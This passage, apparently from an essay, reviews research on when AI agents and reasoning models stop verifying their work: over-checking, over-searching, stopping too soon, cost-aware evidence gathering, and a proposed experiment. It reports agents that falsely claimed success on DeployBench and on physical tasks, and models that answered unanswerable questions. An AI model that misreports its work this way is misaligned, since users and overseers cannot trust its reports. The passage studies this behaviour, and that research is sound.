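Laguna-XS.2 would have solved about half as many of the tasks in nine languages if it had always stopped after its first edit. Cim and colleagues calculate that stopping at the first *correct* repair would save a third to more than half of the steps without losing any solved tasks, but following that rule requires seeing the hidden tests.

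Continuing to work also did some harm. Of the runs that reached a correct repair, 1–8% later broke it and ended with a wrong one. On the tasks in nine languages, Laguna-XS.2 broke a correct repair at some point in 39% of such runs, but restored a correct one in most of them. These agents resemble the copying agent whose checks sometimes introduced ordinary faults for later checks to find.

Cim and colleagues can't tell from their study why the agents went on, because they measured what the agents did and not how likely the agents thought it was that their repairs worked. An agent that kept testing because it was still 30% unsure would leave the same record as one that was 0.1% unsure but always runs five more tests. Weinberger and Hozez, whom Cim and colleagues cite, found that instructions asking for certainty led coding agents to do extra verification, which suggests that the standard of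 proof matters.

### Reasoning past the answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and they can over-check without taking any action. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step at which a model, if asked, would have given its final answer. It reports that 41–52% of the working came after that point, across five models and five sets of problems. Much of this later working verified, rephrased or rederived the same answer. The measure somewhat overstates the waste, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it for good reasons and come back to it. It also counts wrong final answers along with right ones.

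*Know When to Stop* (2026) gives the most literal case of endless verification. It shows a model's working on two problems from a mathematics competition. The model reached the right answer to each, then kept rechecking it until it hit the limit on the length of its output. These are two chosen examples, though, and the checking has little in common with the growing search that Bostrom describes, because the model repeated the same calculation and collected no new kind of evidence. After further training with a method designed to discourage repeated checking, the model gave the same answers with only a brief check.

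*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines two probabilities that determine whether to interrupt a model. The commitment is the chance that the answer it would give now is correct. The verdict is the chance that its eventual answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy when the commitment is higher than the verdict. If the commitment is 0.90 and the verdict is 0.93, continuing raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.03, which must be weighed against the extra text the model would generate. By Good's theorem, an ideal agent's verdict would never be lower than its commitment, but a language model sometimes abandons a correct answer as it continues reasoning.

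Researchers can also mistake a harmless delay for a harmful one. Suppose a model answers 60 easy problems correctly within a thousand words and keeps working on 40 hard ones, with the right answer to 20 of them throughout. Once the easy problems are finished, accuracy among those still in progress drops from 80% to 50%, although no answer has got worse. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* points out that many published curves of accuracy against length have this flaw, so a falling curve doesn't by itself show that a model should have stopped earlier.

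Asking the model whether it is sure may not help much either. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that leading reasoning models are overconfident, particularly when they are wrong, and become more so as they reason for longer. An agent told to stop at 95% confidence could then reach 95% by thinking for long enough, without becoming any more likely to be right, so the threshold would no longer limit its errors.

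### Searching for what nobody knows

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, assembled 1,188 questions, half of them answerable and half unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" A model gets credit for answering the answerable questions correctly and for declining to answer the others.

Across nine models, adding a search tool raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. When OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed between 0 and 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven. Its performance on unanswerable questions kept getting worse, and the cost of each correct response kept rising.

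Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort had a similar effect. From the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while the cost of each correct response almost tripled. A maximiser with no reason to save effort would accept the higher cost for that small gain. But the extra effort also lowered o4-mini's score on unanswerable questions from 46.6% to 45.4%, so it did slightly worse overall.

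An agent that knows a question has no answer gains nothing by searching, just as the copying agent gained nothing from a check once someone had wiped the original folder. A search might still be reasonable if the agent isn't sure whether an answer exists. That uncertainty doesn't explain these results as well, because the models became less willing to say they didn't know after searches that could not have produced the answer. Xie and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when a search result said the answer was unknown, but that finding nothing did not have the same effect.

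Xie and colleagues connect the problem to how developers train reasoning models. Training often rewards a correct final answer regardless of how long the model took, which encourages longer reasoning. Under such a reward, a habit of checking that raises accuracy from 90% to 90.1% is an improvement even if it doubles the length of every answer. In effect, the training reward satisfies the fourth premise of the endless-verification argument, that nothing counts against effort. A model trained this way may check a great deal without ever comparing its remaining doubt with anything, in which case it would check just as much where checking is useless.

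### Stopping too soon

Many agents instead stop too early. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can install and run the software that accompanies research papers. Across five models, 181 runs failed. In 102 of these, the agent chose to stop with time and steps remaining, and in 60 of those 102 it reported success.

GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro account for 32 of the 102 cases, and in all 32 the agent ran a meaningful test before it stopped. But the test checked the wrong thing or was easier to pass than the real one. The agent would have learned nothing by repeating the same test, just as comparing two folders again couldn't reveal that the disk's software misreported their contents.

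In another 32 of the 102 cases, the agent stopped after reporting only partial success. These agents had good reason to doubt their work, since only one of the 33 runs that ended with such a report passed. *DeployBench* doesn't establish whether they could have done more, so some may have been right to give up. Either way, an agent that stops after admitting its work is incomplete behaves very differently from one that can't tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

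Agents also explore too little when they have to discover how something works. In one game in *CausalGame* (2026), agents adjust a seven-part design over several rounds. In 74.4% of 504 sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part. In 9.7% of them, the agent found the right range for the most important part and then submitted a design well outside it. More evidence wouldn't have helped in those sessions, because the agent didn't use what it had.

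Thomas Schmied and colleagues found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025; abstract reproduced by Pihlakas and colleagues) that language models also settle on an option too early in multi-armed bandit problems. Training them with rewards made them explore more. How much evidence a model gathers therefore depends partly on its training, so generalising from one model to another is risky.

Models can differ greatly even on one task. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a set of long exploration tasks, found that some models submitted their results too early and others too late, so it added a version with a fixed number of steps to make comparisons fair. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that carry out physical tasks and separately counted when they reported success although the goal was unmet and when they failed to report it although the goal was met. Models with opposite patterns of error had similar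 overall scores, between about 17% and 25%. A single success rate can therefore hide whether an agent needs more evidence or has trouble recognising that it has enough.

These studies are good evidence that some agents stop, but weaker evidence that agents have a satiable demand for knowledge. An agent may stop early because it is overconfident, plans poorly or habitually gives short answers. A satisficer with a 95% threshold also stops early, but its answers are right 95% of the time.

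### When evidence has a price

If agents follow the stopping rule from decision theory, they should gather less evidence when it costs more. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this most directly, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

In their simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box at once or first look inside one. Each look multiplies the final prize by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so a lower γ shrinks the prize more. With two boxes left, one look reveals where the prize is. If γ is 0.8 and the likelier box has a 70% chance of holding the prize, the agent should look, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. If γ is 0.6, it should guess.

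Qwen3-8B followed the recommended policy in 23% of 100 games when it didn't know the probabilities, and in 94% when it did. Its average prize rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the 0.649 that the recommended policy earned. The comparison is a little unfair to the uninformed model, since nobody could find the best policy without the probabilities. But the informed result shows that even a small model can weigh the value of evidence against how much looking reduces the prize, when given the numbers. Ding and colleagues also apply the two-box rule to three boxes, where it is only approximate. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ at 0.6, the rule favors looking first because 0.5 is below γ, but looking first is worth 0.48 and guessing is worth 0.5.

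The model does much worse when it has to judge its own uncertainty. In a second test, it answered 1,000 factual questions and could search once before each answer, but searching again multiplied its reward by a discount factor, γ. If searching would give it a 58% chance of being right and γ is 0.5, it should search only when its chance of being right without searching is below 29%. Without written reasoning, the model searched on 97.7% of the questions, whether the discount was large or small. When it reasoned first, it searched on 61.4%, but the size of the discount only weakly affected how often it searched.

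Ding and colleagues then gave the model a corrected estimate of its chance of answering unaided. The correction reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from about 62 percentage points to 3. With this estimate, the model searched on 65.3% of the questions, slightly more than before, but far more often when the penalty for searching was small than when it was large. Its average score rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

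In the third experiment, the agent wrote code to read a file whose format it had to guess or test for. Ding and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that fell with each test, which reduced the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13. But the trained model still ran a test before its first attempt every time, even when running the code straight away would have carried a smaller penalty. It had learned to test less overall, but it didn't weigh the penalties in each task until it also received estimates of the likely formats.

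Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, gave agents a budget instead. Each passage cost 0, 1 or 4 units, depending on how hard its source would be to access, and the agent could spend up to 20 units per question. On one set of general questions, a Qwen3-8B agent spent 0.50 units and read 2.47 passages per question on average. It scored 49.9 for overlap with the correct answers, while the best fixed rule for choosing passages scored 45.2 with a budget of 15. On medical questions, where the expensive sources included textbooks, the agent spent about ten times as much.

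Most of the passages Qwen3-8B read on the general questions were free, and it stopped when it could have asked for more free ones. An expected-utility maximiser would do that only if more evidence could not help or if it counted the effort of reading. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B was told to answer only when it had sufficient evidence or nothing useful was within its budget, and it apparently found two or three passages sufficient. Wu and colleagues also found that such behaviour varied a great deal with the model and the task, so this agent's restraint isn't typical of language models.

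An agent also uses tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to decide whether more evidence is worth having. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) tested a simple rule in which a model answers a question twice from memory and searches only if the two answers disagree. Compared with always searching, the rule saved 3,451 tokens per question, but producing the two answers used 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. The success rate fell by 1.87 percentage points. If a thousand tokens are worth half a point of success, the agent ends up 1.25 points worse off. The rule helps only if a thousand tokens are worth more than about 1.5 points. An agent whose searches use few enough tokens may therefore do better to search every time than to decide each time whether it should.

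*SimulCost* (2026) charged models for running physics simulations and had experts read the models' reasoning. The experts found that some models accepted the first stable result and overlooked signs that it was wrong or that a cheaper simulation would do. Other models ran simulations far more precise than the task required. *SimulCost* concludes that models lack a sense of when a result is good enough to stop.

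Part of the difficulty may be that agents don't know how much a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, how much more they would need to spend. Agents that did better at the tasks were only slightly better at these predictions (a correlation of about 0.35). Stopping early when the predictions looked bad saved 28–64% of the tokens in runs that were going to fail. Further training improved the agents' warnings, so they can learn this skill at least partly.

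### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An agent that checks its work five times may be weighing the effort of another check against its remaining doubt, working towards a level of confidence that someone asked for, or repeating what its training rewarded. All three can produce the same five checks, and they lead to different behavior only when the circumstances change.

The copying task would make a good test. Suppose researchers damage 1% of the copies at random, tell the agent so, and let it check and repair them as in the four-check example, where each check finds 90% of the remaining faults. A complete copy earns 10,000 points, and each check deducts one point. The researchers also ask the agent to be 99.98% sure before it stops, though this doesn't affect its score. They score only the copy and the checks, because rewarding accurate reports would give the agent a reason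 to check even when no repair was possible.

The table shows how many checks each kind of agent would make. The habit is set at two checks so that all three agents start with the same number.

| Condition | Weighs price against doubt | Works to the stated confidence | Has a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A check costs a tenth as much | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A complete copy earns ten times as much | 3 | 2 | 2 |
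| Both the check and the copy count for ten times as much | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No fault can be repaired | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent must be 99.998% sure | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Checks cost nothing | continues to the limit | 2 | 2 |

Removing the possibility of repair is the most informative change, because the agent remains just as uncertain but can no longer use the evidence. An agent that still checks is either responding to the doubt itself or checking regardless of doubt. Multiplying both the price and the prize by ten serves as a control. This leaves the best choice unchanged, so an agent that checks more is reacting to the size of the numbers.

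Real agents won't match any column exactly. Training may have left a model with a general tendency toward thoroughness or brevity that the points don't capture, so the change in the number of checks between conditions is more informative than the number itself. Researchers would also have to vary the limit on steps and text. If an agent checks for longer whenever the limit rises, the lower limit was stopping it.

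The endless-verification argument is about the condition with free checks. That condition should also include some damage that the ordinary check can never find, and give the agent access to a different check that can. An agent that wants to reduce its doubt would soon turn to the new check, and then look for others. An agent that merely repeats a habit would keep running the old check, as the model with the competition problems did, and would accumulate no knowledge however long it continued.

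Ding and colleagues' results are a reason to run every test twice, once giving the agent the probabilities and once making it estimate them from past copies. If a model responds correctly only when given the probabilities, it can apply the stopping rule but misjudges its own uncertainty, and better calibration might be enough to correct this.
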